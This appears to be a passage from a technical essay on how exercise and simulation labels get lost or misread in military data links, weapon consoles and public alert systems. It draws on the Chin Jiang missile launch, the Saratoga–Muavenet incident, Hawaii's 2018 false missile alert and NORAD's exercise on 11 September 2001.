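OASIS's Common Alerting Protocol defines the status codes "Actual", "Exercise" and "Test", as well as "Draft", for a message that nobody should act on yet, and "System", for messages that support the alert network's internal functions. NORAD's line checks of 1980 would have belonged under "System". OASIS recommends naming the exercise in a separate note in each exercise message but does not require it, so two exercises on the same network could still be confused. In announcing the standard's approval, OASIS (2010) listed the US Department of Defense among the organisations that had advanced it.

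Military map symbols can show whether what they represent is real or part of an exercise. In the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (MIL-STD-2525D, 2014), a code of at least twenty digits can describe each symbol. The third digit gives the context: 0 for reality, 1 for exercise and 2 for simulation. The fourth gives the identity, such as friend, neutral or hostile. The standard separates exercise from simulation because an exercise may involve real aircraft. A friendly aircraft that plays an enemy is called a "faker", and one that plays a suspect is called a "joker".

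| Track | What is in the sky | Third and fourth digits | If the third digit becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | An actual threat | 06 | No change |
| Faker | A friendly aircraft playing an enemy | 16 | A friendly aircraft appears as an actual threat |
| Simulated hostile | Nothing | 26 | A threat appears in empty sky |

The mistake in the second row is probably the most dangerous for the people in the exercise, because a crew that acts on it could shoot down its own side's aircraft. However, under the standard, designating a track as hostile does not necessarily give clearance to engage it.

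On the screen, the frame around a symbol depends on the context. Exercise and simulation each have their own set of frames, and a training track has "-T" added to the "X" in the exercise frame. Fakers and jokers are red, like real enemies, so colour does not distinguish them. This matters on a crowded display because the standard allows a system to draw a track as a plain coloured dot with no frame, and a faker drawn this way looks the same as an enemy. In the standard's example, the user reduces friendly objects to dots and keeps full symbols for possible threats, which would make this confusion less likely. However, the list of permitted display options does not reserve dots for real tracks.

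The numeric codes are also optional, though the standard highly recommends them. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has since replaced the 2014 edition, so it is the right source of codes for checking a display in service.

A track has often travelled over a tactical data link before it appears on a map. *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* describes how these links distribute information from radar, sonar, electronic warfare equipment and visual observation, each link with its own message standard. The main NATO link is Link 16. Its air track message, J3.2, has separate indicators for exercises and simulation, in the same opening group of fields as the emergency indicator.

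The public can learn only part of how these fields work. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction of the Link 16 standard from public sources, omits classified and controlled information and gives a confidence level for each item. Whether a particular system handles the two indicators correctly matters more in practice. Conventional Link 16 testing does not cover every field, so a system can pass its trials without anyone checking how it handles a track marked as simulated.

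### How a simulated track arrives as a real one

Suppose a simulator creates a hostile aircraft for an air defence exercise and sends its track over Link 16. The message contains a track number, a position, a speed and an identity, and its simulation indicator is on. Every Link 16 console in the exercise shows the track correctly.

A headquarters outside the exercise uses a different message format, so a gateway translates messages for it. The gateway's programmers listed the fields that the headquarters needed: track number, position, speed and identity. They left out the simulation indicator because the headquarters had not yet taken part in an exercise. The gateway copies the four fields correctly and drops the rest.

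At the headquarters, a data-fusion program combines this report with others from radars and ground observers. It finds no existing track nearby, so it creates a new one and builds a map symbol for it. The identity is hostile, so the program sets the fourth digit to 6. It has no data on the context, so the third digit stays at 0, the value it had when the program set aside memory for it. The code that began as 26 is now 06, and the officer at the screen sees the symbol for a real enemy aircraft. No program in the chain has reported an error.

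Knogin sells Argus, a platform that fuses data from several sources. The company says Argus's Link 16 decoder extracts track number, position, velocity, force affiliation and the mode of the identification transponder. Argus then makes the tracks available for fusion with ground positions, radar tracks and acoustic detections. The published list of extracted fields does not include an exercise or simulation indicator. A short product description can easily omit a field that the software carries, so the list doesn't prove that Argus drops the indicator, but it gives buyers a reason to ask.

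Labels can also lose information when they are converted between two editions of the same standard. In the older edition of the map symbols, a single letter gave both the identity and the exercise status. Carmenta's *MIL-STD-2525C Appendix A SIDC identifiers*, part of the documentation for a mapping program, lists H for hostile and K for faker, but no letter for a simulated track. A programmer converting a simulated hostile to the older code must therefore choose between two wrong letters. H marks it as a real enemy, while K keeps the exercise warning but means that a friendly aircraft is flying there. If another program later converts K back to the newer code, the result is 16, and the information that no aircraft was there is permanently lost.

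A fusion program may receive two reports that seem to describe one object, with only one of them labeled as simulated. If the program combines them into a track labeled as simulated, it may hide a real aircraft, and if it labels the track as real, it may show an attack that isn't happening. The program should therefore keep two tracks, even though they clutter the screen.

A lost label is harder to notice in a summary. A program that reports "twelve hostile tracks" may have counted ten real ones and two from a simulator. Each track still has its label, but the next headquarters receives only the total, which has none. The program should send separate totals for real and simulated tracks.

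Public alerts can also lose their exercise marking on the receiving device. OASIS notes that some devices, such as those for text messages, may show only a short headline. The status code that marks an exercise is in a different field, so a person could receive an exercise message that shows only a tsunami warning. Senders can guard against this by also putting the word "exercise" in the headline.

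The protocol also allows a sender to add a digital signature so that the receiver can detect whether the message was altered on the way. This would reveal that a gateway had changed "Exercise" to "Actual". But if a gateway converts the message to another format, the original signature no longer matches, and the receiver has to trust the gateway.

### What a missing label should mean

In the worked example, the gateway lost the label, but the false attack appeared because the map program treated data with a blank label as real. Designers can choose a different default for blank labels.

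The 2014 map standard makes it easy to mark exercise data as real by mistake. Zero means "unknown" in several of its fields, including object type and unit size, but it means "reality" in the context field. Programs often fill new memory with zeros, so a context that nobody has set will often be read as real. The digits 3 to 9 in that field were reserved for future use, so one of them could have meant "context not stated".

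The OASIS Common Alerting Protocol requires every alert to state its status, such as "Actual" or "Exercise". Status has no default value, whereas an alert that omits its language is assumed to be in American English. The status codes also lack the "Unknown" option that the codes for urgency, severity and certainty include. A gateway that receives an unlabelled report from an old sensor must therefore choose a status or refuse to pass the report on.

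There is a serious argument for treating unlabelled data as live. Some old sensors have no field for a label, and most of what they report is real. A program that held back every unlabelled report could hold back a report of a real attack. Operators who saw a display full of tracks marked "unknown" would also soon learn to ignore the word.

How likely an unlabelled message is to be real depends on its subject. Suppose, for illustration, that a network carries a thousand real aircraft tracks for every simulated one, and that both lose their labels equally often. An unlabelled aircraft track is then almost certainly real. Suppose the same network also carries a thousand simulated reports of nuclear attack each year, and that one in a thousand loses its label. About one unlabelled attack report would then arrive each year, and so far every one would have been false. Treating unlabelled messages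 as real is therefore a good default for aircraft tracks but a poor one for attack reports, which could start a war.

A false report of nuclear attack and a missed one would both be disastrous, so designers cannot choose the default for unlabelled reports only from how likely they are to be real. It makes more sense to set different defaults for people and machines. The display should show an unlabelled attack report immediately, marked as status unknown, and the officer can then ask the sender. A program that can sound a siren or fire a weapon without human action should act only on a message explicitly marked as live.

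That rule does not work where nobody has time to ask. A ship's automatic defences may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and a crew would not want them to wait because a label was missing. If unlabelled data must count as live, designers should not rely on labels to stop exercise data from triggering the weapons. The exercise data needs a separate channel that cannot reach the weapons, or a separate copy of the system.

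Whichever default the designers choose, engineers have to test it on the complete chain. They send one track of each kind from every source, including one with no label and one with a contradictory label, and check what appears on every screen at the far end. They have to repeat the test whenever anybody replaces a gateway or updates a message format. They also have to make sure that the people watching those screens won't respond to the test by starting aircraft engines, which NORAD's engineers did not do on 6 June 1980.

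## Showing operators which mode a console or weapon is in

A console that labels every track correctly can still be dangerous if the operator is wrong about what its buttons will do. Many weapon consoles have a training mode and a combat mode, and the same button does different things in each. A *mode error* is taking an action that would be right in one mode when the system is in another.

Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, described mode errors in the early 1980s in his work on action slips. A slip is doing something other than what one intended, whereas a mistake is doing what one intended when the intention itself was wrong. A mode error is usually a slip. For example, someone types a sentence into a text editor that is in command mode, and the editor treats each letter as an instruction. More typing practice would not help, because the typist was wrong only about which mode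 the editor was in.

Norman advised designers to have as few modes as possible and to mark the remaining ones distinctly. He also advised using different commands in different modes, so that a command given in the wrong mode does no harm. A training mode deliberately breaks this last rule so that crews can practise the same actions they would take in combat.

### Why people lose track

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots in highly automated cockpits and found that even experienced crews lost track of which mode the automation was in. It had many modes and could switch between them without a command from the pilot, for instance on reaching a set altitude. Pilots can remember a change they made by hand, but when the automation makes the change, the only sign may be a short abbreviation on a display, which they have to notice and interpret.

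A small label on a weapon console fails for a similar reason. People check a mode indicator when they are unsure, so an operator who feels sure of the wrong mode is unlikely to look at it. Stress also narrows attention to what is immediate, such as the target or the next step in the procedure. A label in the corner of the screen is then easy to miss, especially if it has always read "training" before.

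### Kaohsiung, 1 July 2016

The Taiwanese patrol ship *Chin Jiang* was docked at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung, waiting for examiners to come aboard for its yearly evaluation. At about 8:15 a.m. it launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile with a live warhead. The missile hit a fishing boat about 40 nautical miles away, killing its captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring the three other people on board.

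The fullest account of the accident is the investigation report (*調查報告*) by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials. The Control Yuan held 83 interview sessions on the accident. The published report redacts the names of the ship and the missile, but the Control Yuan's gazette (*監察院公報*) gives both.

Two kinds of device should have prevented the rehearsal from causing a real launch. Training simulators, fitted at missile positions 1 and 2, would stop a launch order from firing anything. Firing connectors are plugs that carry the launch order from the console to a missile, and the firing sequence could not run without them. Positions 3 and 4 held live missiles and had no simulators, so they should have had no connectors.

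Control of the connectors failed first. The ship's weapons officer took out five without entering them in the register, although he had only two simulators to use them with. Chen Ming-hsiu, the chief petty officer in charge of fire control, then had a subordinate connect four, two of them to live missiles. The maintenance instructions forbade connecting live missiles unless the test required it, and then an officer or supervisor had to be present and the system had to be in test mode.

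When a display then proved faulty, Chen ordered the connectors removed, and his subordinate left them in the radar room. Kao Chia-chun, the petty officer responsible for the missiles, found them there and put all four back on his own initiative, again with no officer supervising.

After the crew replaced the display panel, Chen told Kao to enter two imaginary targets and keep the system ready for the examiners. The console was in combat mode. The maintenance instructions required training mode and two people for checking the console's link to the missiles, but Chen left Kao alone while he reported the repair to the executive officer and went to get a drink of water.

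Kao had slept for about four hours before he practised the launch procedure. He chose a salvo in which several missiles arrive at the target together, and the system automatically selected missiles 1 and 3. According to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), a simulator stopped one of them, but the other was live.

Accounts differ on how the console ended up in combat mode. On the day of the accident, an unnamed defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that an enlisted man had switched it from simulation to combat. According to the Central News Agency's August summary, the ministry's own report said that Chen had set combat mode for two of the missiles. The Control Yuan found that the console was still in combat mode when Kao began his rehearsal, and that nobody had changed it to training mode as the rules required. The Control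 Yuan's version is the best supported because it followed dozens of interviews and an inspection of the ship.

The Control Yuan did not establish what Kao believed about the mode. He may have forgotten that the console was in combat mode, or he may have known and trusted the simulators to stop anything he launched. Only forgetting would be a mode error in the strict sense. In either case he treated a live missile as part of a rehearsal, which is a form of *real read as exercise*.

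Chen's decision to connect live missiles followed several years of inconsistent guidance. Under the scoring sheet used until 2013, crews were supposed to carry out the check with the simulator and in training mode. The 2014 version dropped both conditions, and the 2015 version mentioned the simulator again but not training mode. Some crews concluded that a fully ready ship should have its live missiles connected. Two of the twelve ships in the class had been drawing extra connectors for their evaluations, and the examiners had not corrected them. The missile had been on these ships for nearly six years, but the navy had not written a drill manual for it.

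The evaluation should not have taken place that day, because the captain had been in command for less than three months. A staff officer had therefore removed *Chin Jiang* from the list, but headquarters sent out the wrong attachment, which still listed the ship.

The defence ministry blamed poor discipline and supervision. The Control Yuan called the accident a failure of the navy's internal controls as a whole and formally censured the ministry in its *糾正案文*. In 2017 a court convicted three crew members of causing death by negligence. The Taipei Times reported sentences of 18 months for Kao and two years for Chen. An appeal court upheld two of the three sentences and reduced the other, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018).

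### The Aegean, 2 October 1992

During the NATO exercise Display Determination, the missile launcher crew on the American aircraft carrier USS *Saratoga* believed an attack was real, while the officers giving the orders knew it was a drill. A new phase of the exercise had begun at midnight. The Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, one of three nearby ships playing the enemy, was about three miles away. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* reported that the exercise rules required *Saratoga*'s Sea Sparrow missiles to stay in their canisters.

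The US Naval Safety Command later reconstructed the night from the Navy's court of inquiry. In the ship's combat direction centre, a tactical action officer gave the orders and a weapons coordinator passed them to the operator of the target acquisition console. The operator relayed them to two petty officers in the aft missile mount, one working the radar and the other the firing console. The two in the mount could not hear the officers, and during the firing sequence the operator was the only person in the centre they could talk to on their circuit.

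| Time | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:30 | An officer set up a simulated missile attack at short notice | A briefing for everyone taking part |
| After 23:30 | A supervisor woke the missile crew, and the tactical action officer told him to hurry | A clear statement to all of them that this was a drill |
| 23:45 | The target operator took over an empty console | A handover; higher orders required someone at this console at all times |
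| 23:53 | The tactical action officer gave permission to "arm and tune" | Knowledge of the phrase, which the missile crew had learned to use only for real firing |
| 23:54 | The radar operator asked, "Is this the real thing?" and the target operator said yes | A check with the officers |
| About 23:55 | One of the missile crew set the launcher's switches and plugs for firing | A checklist for drills in which nothing should fire |
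| 00:03 | The tactical action officer gave the order to fire | The captain's involvement in the firing sequence |
| 00:04 | The firing operator launched two missiles | An independent way to tell whether the target was a friend |

When the target operator reported the launch, the reply was "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles hit *Muavenet*'s bridge 17 seconds after launch. Yaylali (2025), in *Lest We Forget*, names the five dead: Commander Kudret Güngör (the ship's captain), Ensign Alpertunga Akan, Petty Officer Serkan Aktepe, Sergeant Mustafa Kılınç and Private Recep Akan. The Naval Safety Command lists another 13 people as seriously injured. The Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* reported 15 injured, which may include people with lighter wounds.

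The missile crew had some reason to believe the attack was real. They had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, the lieutenant on the telephone sounded urgent, and they could hear jets on the deck above. One of them first thought the call was part of an exercise, but each new cue suggested that it was real, and the officers never used the word "exercise" in their instructions to the target operator.

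The court of inquiry found that the firing operator had made no error. He had done what he was trained to do on hearing those words. The court recommended standard terms for real and simulated firing, a checklist for non-firing drills, and a rule that people repeat orders back. It also wanted new equipment that would let the officers in the centre stop a launch themselves.

One inspector had rated *Saratoga*'s combat direction centre the best of all the carriers he had examined. Yet five years earlier, in another exercise, one of the ship's jets had shot down a US Air Force aircraft that was playing an opponent. The Naval Safety Command attributes that accident, too, largely to assumptions and informal communication.

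### Marking the whole screen

A coloured border or background that stays on the whole time is harder to miss than a small label. Operators can see it while looking at something else, and a supervisor can check it from across the room. It costs little and is quick to remove.

People also stop noticing things that are always there, so a border would be most useful if it looked very different in the two modes and crews regularly worked in both. It works poorly when real and simulated tracks share a screen, because it shows only the console's mode and each track still needs its own label.

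The accident on *Chin Jiang* suggests that showing the console's mode is not enough. A red border labelled "combat" would have been accurate, but Kao would have learned nothing from it if he already knew the mode. He needed to know that the salvo he had chosen included a live missile at position 3. A better display would show what is connected at each position and, before the last step, which missiles will leave the ship if the operator continues.

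The last person to act must also be able to see the indicator. On *Saratoga*, a sign in the combat direction centre would have helped the target operator, but the missile crew were in another part of the ship. They needed their own sign, controlled by the officer running the drill, so that they did not have to rely on what the target operator said.

A mode sign switched on by hand shows what someone intended, which may differ from what the equipment is doing. On 6 March 1980, NORAD's "test override" lights were on while a wrongly set switch sent test data out as real. A sign controlled by a sensor on the switch or the firing circuit would be more reliable.

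Designers must also decide what an unlit lamp means. If a console lights a lamp only for live fire, a burnt-out bulb makes a loaded weapon look safe. If it lights a lamp only for training, a burnt-out bulb makes a drill look real, as the missile crew on *Saratoga* believed their drill was. It is safer to show a separate sign for each mode and treat the absence of both as a fault.

### Keys, plugs and missing parts

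A physical barrier can work even when the operator is wrong about the mode. On the *Chin Jiang*, an operator sent the same order to two missiles from a console in combat mode. The missile with a simulator stayed on the ship, but the other launched and killed a man.

The US Navy turned to physical barriers within days of the *Muavenet* accident, before its investigators had found the cause. It ordered crews to remove certain parts needed for firing from their Sea Sparrow systems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). This prevented crews from launching a missile because they misunderstood a drill, but also from firing when under attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* reported that the order affected dozens of ships that relied on the Sea Sparrow against sea-skimming missiles and fast attack boats. Because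 of this risk, commanders could keep the system working on ships that needed it for self-defence.

A plug or key also gives little protection if the person holding it has made the same mistake as everyone else. *Saratoga*'s launcher could not fire until someone set its switches and plugs by hand, and one of the missile crew did so because he thought the ship was about to fight. The safeguard might have worked if he had needed a part from an officer who knew about the drill, since asking for it would have exposed the misunderstanding. On *Chin Jiang* an officer held the connectors, but he handed over too many.

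People also tend to refit parts that are left lying around. Kao refitted the connectors because he found them in the radar room and apparently thought the job was unfinished. Later that month the navy ruled that crews must never use a simulator and a firing connector separately. Engineers could enforce the same rule by making a training connector that fits only the simulator and keeping the live ones locked away. Vice Admiral Mei Chia-shu said the navy would redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches, according to Chen Wei-han's *MND explains cause of missile incident*.

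MIL-STD-1472, the US military's general standard for human engineering, includes rules on preventing people from operating a control by accident. Designers can recess a control, cover it, make it stiffer, or require another action first. These measures work well against accidental contact, and they would have helped on *Chin Jiang* if Kao had hit the button by accident, as Mei said. But the Control Yuan found that Kao was practising the launch procedure, and someone doing that will lift the cover as one of the steps. On *Saratoga*, the firing operator pressed the button on purpose.

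For mode errors, the extra action therefore has to differ between training and combat. For live fire, a console could require a key that crews never use in drills. Crews would get less practice with that step, but they could rehearse it separately on an empty launcher.

### Returning to live operation automatically

Crews that train on their working consoles need to return to real duty quickly if an attack begins. The system could leave training mode automatically when it detects a real threat. This would save the seconds an operator needs to recognise the situation and change the mode, and it would still work if nobody remembered to do it.

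However, it would also create the kind of uncommanded mode change that Sarter and Woods found pilots were likely to miss. An operator halfway through a simulated launch could press the next button just after the console had gone live. And if the system classified a simulated target as real, as the radar computer in California did in March 1980, the exercise would arm the weapon.

Designers can make the display and the weapon change modes separately. When a real threat appears, the system could stop the exercise, clear the simulated tracks from the screen, cancel any half-finished launch order and sound an alarm that it never uses in training. The weapon would stay disarmed until a person enabled live fire. This would delay the response somewhat, but it would prevent a drill from turning into a real launch in the middle of a procedure.

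If that step would delay a ship's last defences too long, the crew should keep those defences out of the exercise and have a dedicated operator on watch for them.

### A second person's consent

Many forces require two people for dangerous actions, because one may notice what the other has missed. The rules on *Chin Jiang* required two, but Chen left the room. Had he stayed, he might well have asked what Kao was doing. If the console had needed a second switch, too far from the first for one person to reach both, Kao could not have launched anything alone.

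Agreement among the people involved in the *Saratoga* launch made the confusion worse. The target operator asked for permission to arm the missiles, the weapons coordinator passed on the request, and the tactical action officer approved it, thinking it was a step in a drill. The target operator took his approval as proof that the attack was real.

Consent is therefore useful only if both people know what they are approving. A request could state the mode and the effect, such as "request permission to arm live missiles, real target", and the officer would have to repeat it back. An officer running a drill would find it hard to approve those words without thinking. The two people also need separate sources of information where possible, because someone who knows only what the other person has said cannot check much.

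A small ship may not have a second qualified person to confirm an action in every drill, and waiting for an answer could be fatal in a real attack. Equipment that lets an officer veto a launch is faster because the operator does not have to wait, but it does not prevent a mistaken launch if the officer notices the problem too late. On *Saratoga* the tactical action officer gave the order to fire himself, so a veto would have helped only if he or another officer had realised in time that the missiles were armed.

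### Does strong marking spoil the exercise?

Commanders reasonably object that a crew that sees a bright border and hears "exercise" in every order knows nothing is at stake, and may be more relaxed than in combat. Only a surprise drill can show how people behave when they think an attack is real.

The *Muavenet* inquiry wanted crews to train as they would fight, meaning that everyone who would take part in a real engagement should be at their post and briefed beforehand. *Saratoga*'s crew could have practised nearly all the same skills if they had known it was a drill. They could still have discovered how long it took to staff the consoles, that a headset was missing and that the officers did not understand "arm and tune".

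Surprise is harder to replace. If a commander needs to know how a crew reacts to an attack it believes is real, the safest way to find out is to use a simulator ashore, or a launcher from which someone outside the drill has removed the missiles. The commander can then deceive the crew completely, because an error about the mode cannot kill anyone.

The worry about readiness applies much more to removing parts from a launcher, which a crew needs time to refit, than to showing a border on a screen, which a switch can turn off. When the Navy restricted the Sea Sparrow in October 1992, *Saratoga* was expecting orders to the Adriatic. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy would probably lift the restriction for the ship if it went to help enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia.

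## Announcing, running and stopping an exercise

On *Saratoga*, the missile crew did not know that the officers were running a drill. Armed forces and warning agencies try to prevent this with a fixed procedure. They announce the exercise and mark its messages with a spoken or written prefix. Control staff introduce the simulated events, and everyone learns a phrase that means an event is real. At the end, they give an order to stop the exercise and check that nothing simulated remains on the system.

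Investigators have closely examined two days when this procedure came under strain. On 13 January 2018, a drill at a state agency in Hawaii ended in a public warning of a missile attack. On 11 September 2001, an American air defence sector was due to resume an exercise when the hijackings began.

### Who has to know

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had spent months practising how to warn the islands of a missile. Its drill began with a mock call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a launch, and was supposed to end with a test message to a federal computer, which would pass nothing on to the public. *Remarks of James Wiley* (Wiley, 2018) set out the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks.

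The agency often ran this drill without warning the officers who would have to respond. The night shift completed one without trouble in the early hours of 13 January. The night-shift supervisor then decided to surprise the day shift with another during the 8 a.m. handover, because officers would find it hard to respond properly then.

The night supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes before it began. The day supervisor thought it was for the outgoing shift, and so was not in the watch centre when it started. McGinnis (2018) added in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to the Senate, that nobody had given the day supervisor written notice. A note naming the shift and the time would probably have put a supervisor in the room. The supervisor responsible for the officers on watch has to know about a drill in advance, even if it is meant to surprise the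 officers.

In 2001, by contrast, everyone knew about the air defence sector's exercise, Vigilant Guardian, but few could say when it was running. According to oredigger61, an announcement on 6 September set exercise hours of 10:00 to 22:00 each day, but the staff started when the day's events required. One event began early in the morning and another ran through the night. At 9:15 on 11 September an off-duty colleague telephoned to ask whether the exercise was on hold. The answer was "not at this time", although that day's exercise play had not started. Announced hours cannot help anyone judge whether an event belongs to the exercise if the staff do not keep to them.

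### The spoken prefix

At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor in Hawaii called the day shift, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. Three warning officers received it over a speakerphone. The recording opened with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the agency's script required. It then departed from the script and gave the text of the broadcast warning for a real attack, including the sentence "This is not a drill". It closed with the same three words it had opened with.

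The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he sent a live missile alert to the whole state. The other officers had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill.

Early reports blamed a wrong menu choice. MPR News' *Hawaii worker thought missile alert real* (2018) reported that the FCC had ruled this out, but Wiley said investigators could not tell whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had picked the wrong template during what he knew was a drill, because he had refused to speak to them. The officer remembered the misleading sentence correctly, which is consistent with his account but does not prove it.

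The FCC's final report accepted that he had believed the threat was real. It called his failure to hear or understand the instructions "the primary human error", in a passage quoted by the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. That is a lot of blame to put on one listener, given that the recording contradicted itself. The state's report was harsher. It said he had confused drills with real events before, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*. If so, the agency had even more reason not to let him send an alert alone.

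### Events from the control staff

Control staff also have to play everyone outside the exercise. In 2001, the north-eastern sector's simulation cell played civilian controllers. oredigger61 found that the exercise on 10 September had included the hijacking of a Cuban airliner with asylum seekers on board. A crew that took a telephone report of a hijacking the next morning had good reason to wonder whether the caller was a real controller or a member of the simulation cell.

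Exercise orders can also reach people outside the exercise by accident. On 9 September someone told Major Nasypany, who ran the sector's operations floor, to pass an exercise message to all the radar sites. Those sites were not taking part, and nobody was sure how to comply. oredigger61 thinks it likely that the staff only simulated the calls. If they had made the calls, the radar sites would have received an invented order without being told it was invented. Control staff need a list of who is in the exercise, and they have to play the part of anyone who is not on it.

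The sector used a different radio call sign for the exercise, "Absence" instead of its usual "Huntress". A separate call sign marks every transmission, but it requires people to break a habit. On 10 September, oredigger61 notes, a senior officer began to say "Huntress" and corrected himself. On the 11th, a controller who had been working in the simulation cell made the opposite mistake, answering a call from NORAD with "sim".

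### Words that mean "real"

During an exercise, crews also need a phrase for events that are not part of it. American air defenders say "real world", and British and Commonwealth soldiers say "no duff".

If crews mark only exercise messages, anyone who misses the prefix will take an invented event for a real one. Marking only real messages creates the opposite risk. Marking both is safer, because an unmarked message then prompts the recipient to ask whether it is real or part of the exercise. Jeremy Powell asked this when a hijacking was reported by Boston's controllers, who were not in the exercise and had no reason to add "real world". Asking helps only if control staff must answer truthfully, even while playing a part.

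Every exercise script also has to leave out any phrase that means "real". The Hawaii recording included both an exercise marker and "This is not a drill", so each listener had to decide which to believe. The second phrase had particular force because Hawaiians had heard it in 1941, at the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The FCC advised agencies to leave the sentence out of exercises, KALW (2018) reported. It also recommended limiting which employees may write or change drill messages, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). Limiting who may write the messages would probably help more, since a supervisor who is free to improvise could still use a different misleading phrase.

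### How a drill reached the public

The last step of the Hawaii drill was to choose a test message from a menu that also listed the live ones. Officers used the same screen and log-in for both. Whichever kind they chose, the program then displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and did not offer the text for review. Wiley found that other agencies commonly kept live alerts behind a separate log-in or in a separate application, and that some programs marked the test screen with colours or watermarks.

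No rule required a second officer to approve the alert. McGinnis concluded that such a rule would have prevented it, since only one officer was mistaken. This is convincing because the colleagues who would have had to approve the alert had heard the exercise prefix themselves.

Most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds, and the system gave them no discretion to question it. The rest had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. McGinnis said this was being corrected, which will help in a real attack but also spread the next false alert further.

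### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false. Wiley's timeline shows where the rest of the time went.

| Time | Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:08 | 1 | The officer's own mobile phone sounded the alert |
| 8:09 | 2 | The state's adjutant general told the governor that it was false |
| 8:12 | 5 | The agency cancelled further transmission |
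| 8:20 | 13 | The agency posted a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | 20 | Staff met to discuss a correction over phones, radio and television |
| 8:30 | 23 | The agency called FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which took 45 seconds to agree on the type of message |
| 8:45 | 38 | The correction went out |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert, but it could not recall messages already on people's phones or notify people that they were safe. Residents would have had at most 12 to 15 minutes between a real warning and the missile's arrival, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Anyone who relied only on phone alerts therefore kept waiting for more than 20 minutes after a missile would have arrived.

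The correction to the Hawaii alert was delayed mainly because nobody had planned for a false alert. The agency had no prepared correction and had to work out which type of message to use. Overloaded telephone lines added to the delay. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) says that staff had access to a priority telephone service for emergencies, but none reported using it. Three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese broadcaster NHK issued a false missile warning and corrected it in five minutes, according to TRT World's *Japan issues false alarm about a North Korean missile launch*.

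A correction also has to state that the event never happened. In June 2026 a technical fault caused the United Arab Emirates to send a false missile warning. Mishra (2026) reported in *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert* that the authorities sent an all-clear, then asked people to disregard the warning. Someone who saw only the all-clear could reasonably have concluded that a real missile threat had passed.

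### The rules since 2018

Hawaii suspended its missile drills and began requiring two officers for every alert and test. It also wrote a template for corrections, promised supervisors advance notice of all drills and asked its software supplier to separate the test screen from the live one. The FCC's final report recommended similar measures to every state.

Congress went further in December 2019, when it moved primary authority to warn the public of a missile from the states to the federal government (*Integrated public alert and warning system*, 2020). The law also required FEMA to set minimum standards for state and local alerts. These had to cover how to test the software without sending an alert and whether one person may send an alert, which the law left FEMA to decide. Moving this authority removes one route to a false missile alert, though a federal officer could misunderstand a drill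 in the same way.

The FCC has also written rules for "live code" tests, which use the codes of a real emergency. The eCFR's *Tests of EAS procedures* allows broadcasters to take part in no more than two a year. The organisers must tell the public beforehand that there is no emergency, coordinate with the police and fire services and, as far as the technology allows, say in the message that it is a test. For national tests, the FCC must give broadcasters at least two months' notice. In FCC (2018), the commission announced that broadcasters would also have to report any false alert they discovered they had sent.

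These rules would not have stopped the Hawaii alert, because nobody there meant the drill to reach the public. A newer proposal, which would require broadcasters to authenticate every alert before transmitting it, would not have stopped it either. The commission circulated a draft in June (FCC, 2026) and published the proposal in July as *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026). Authentication protects against forged alerts, but an authorised officer sent the Hawaii alert from the right terminal.

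Exercise messages can still reach people outside the exercise. In February 2026, security staff at Michigan State University sent students, parents and alumni a message that began "DRILL, EMERGENCY, ACTIVE VIOLENCE INCIDENT", days before the anniversary of a fatal shooting there. According to FOX 47 News' *MSU sends false emergency alert*, they had been trying to "enhance" a routine monthly exercise. They corrected the message within two minutes. Although "DRILL" was the first word, at least one student was unsure what to do, since people outside an exercise have no reason to expect its messages.

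### Clearing the screens on 11 September

Nasypany had his crews turn off their sim switches at about 9:30, before any order to stop the exercise reached him. That cleared the sector's screens, but switching off a display does not stop its feed from reaching other sites.

NORAD's technicians in Cheyenne Mountain dealt with the rest much later. oredigger61 gives the sequence from the recordings. At 10:11 they telephoned to have all exercise inputs terminated, but reached the wrong desk. At 10:14 they reached the surveillance section and asked it to end the "exercise side only", a useful distinction when the same people are handling real tracks. At 10:20 they asked each sector in turn to confirm, and the north-eastern sector answered, "Northeast, nothing going out, exercise." A roll call like this is a good check because staff at each site have to look at their own system and reply. But it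 came about 100 minutes after Boston's first call, and the last hijacked aircraft had already crashed.

Stopping an exercise can also require reversing changes to real operations. During the night of 10 September, the scenario put the western air defence sector out of action. The north-eastern sector took over the west, and the south-eastern sector took over the north-east, for actual air defence as well as for the exercise. They transferred radar sites one by one. The north-eastern sector had its own area back before morning. If the attack had come during the handover, the sectors would still have had to reverse a slow transfer after an order to stop the exercise.

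### Did the exercise hinder the defence?

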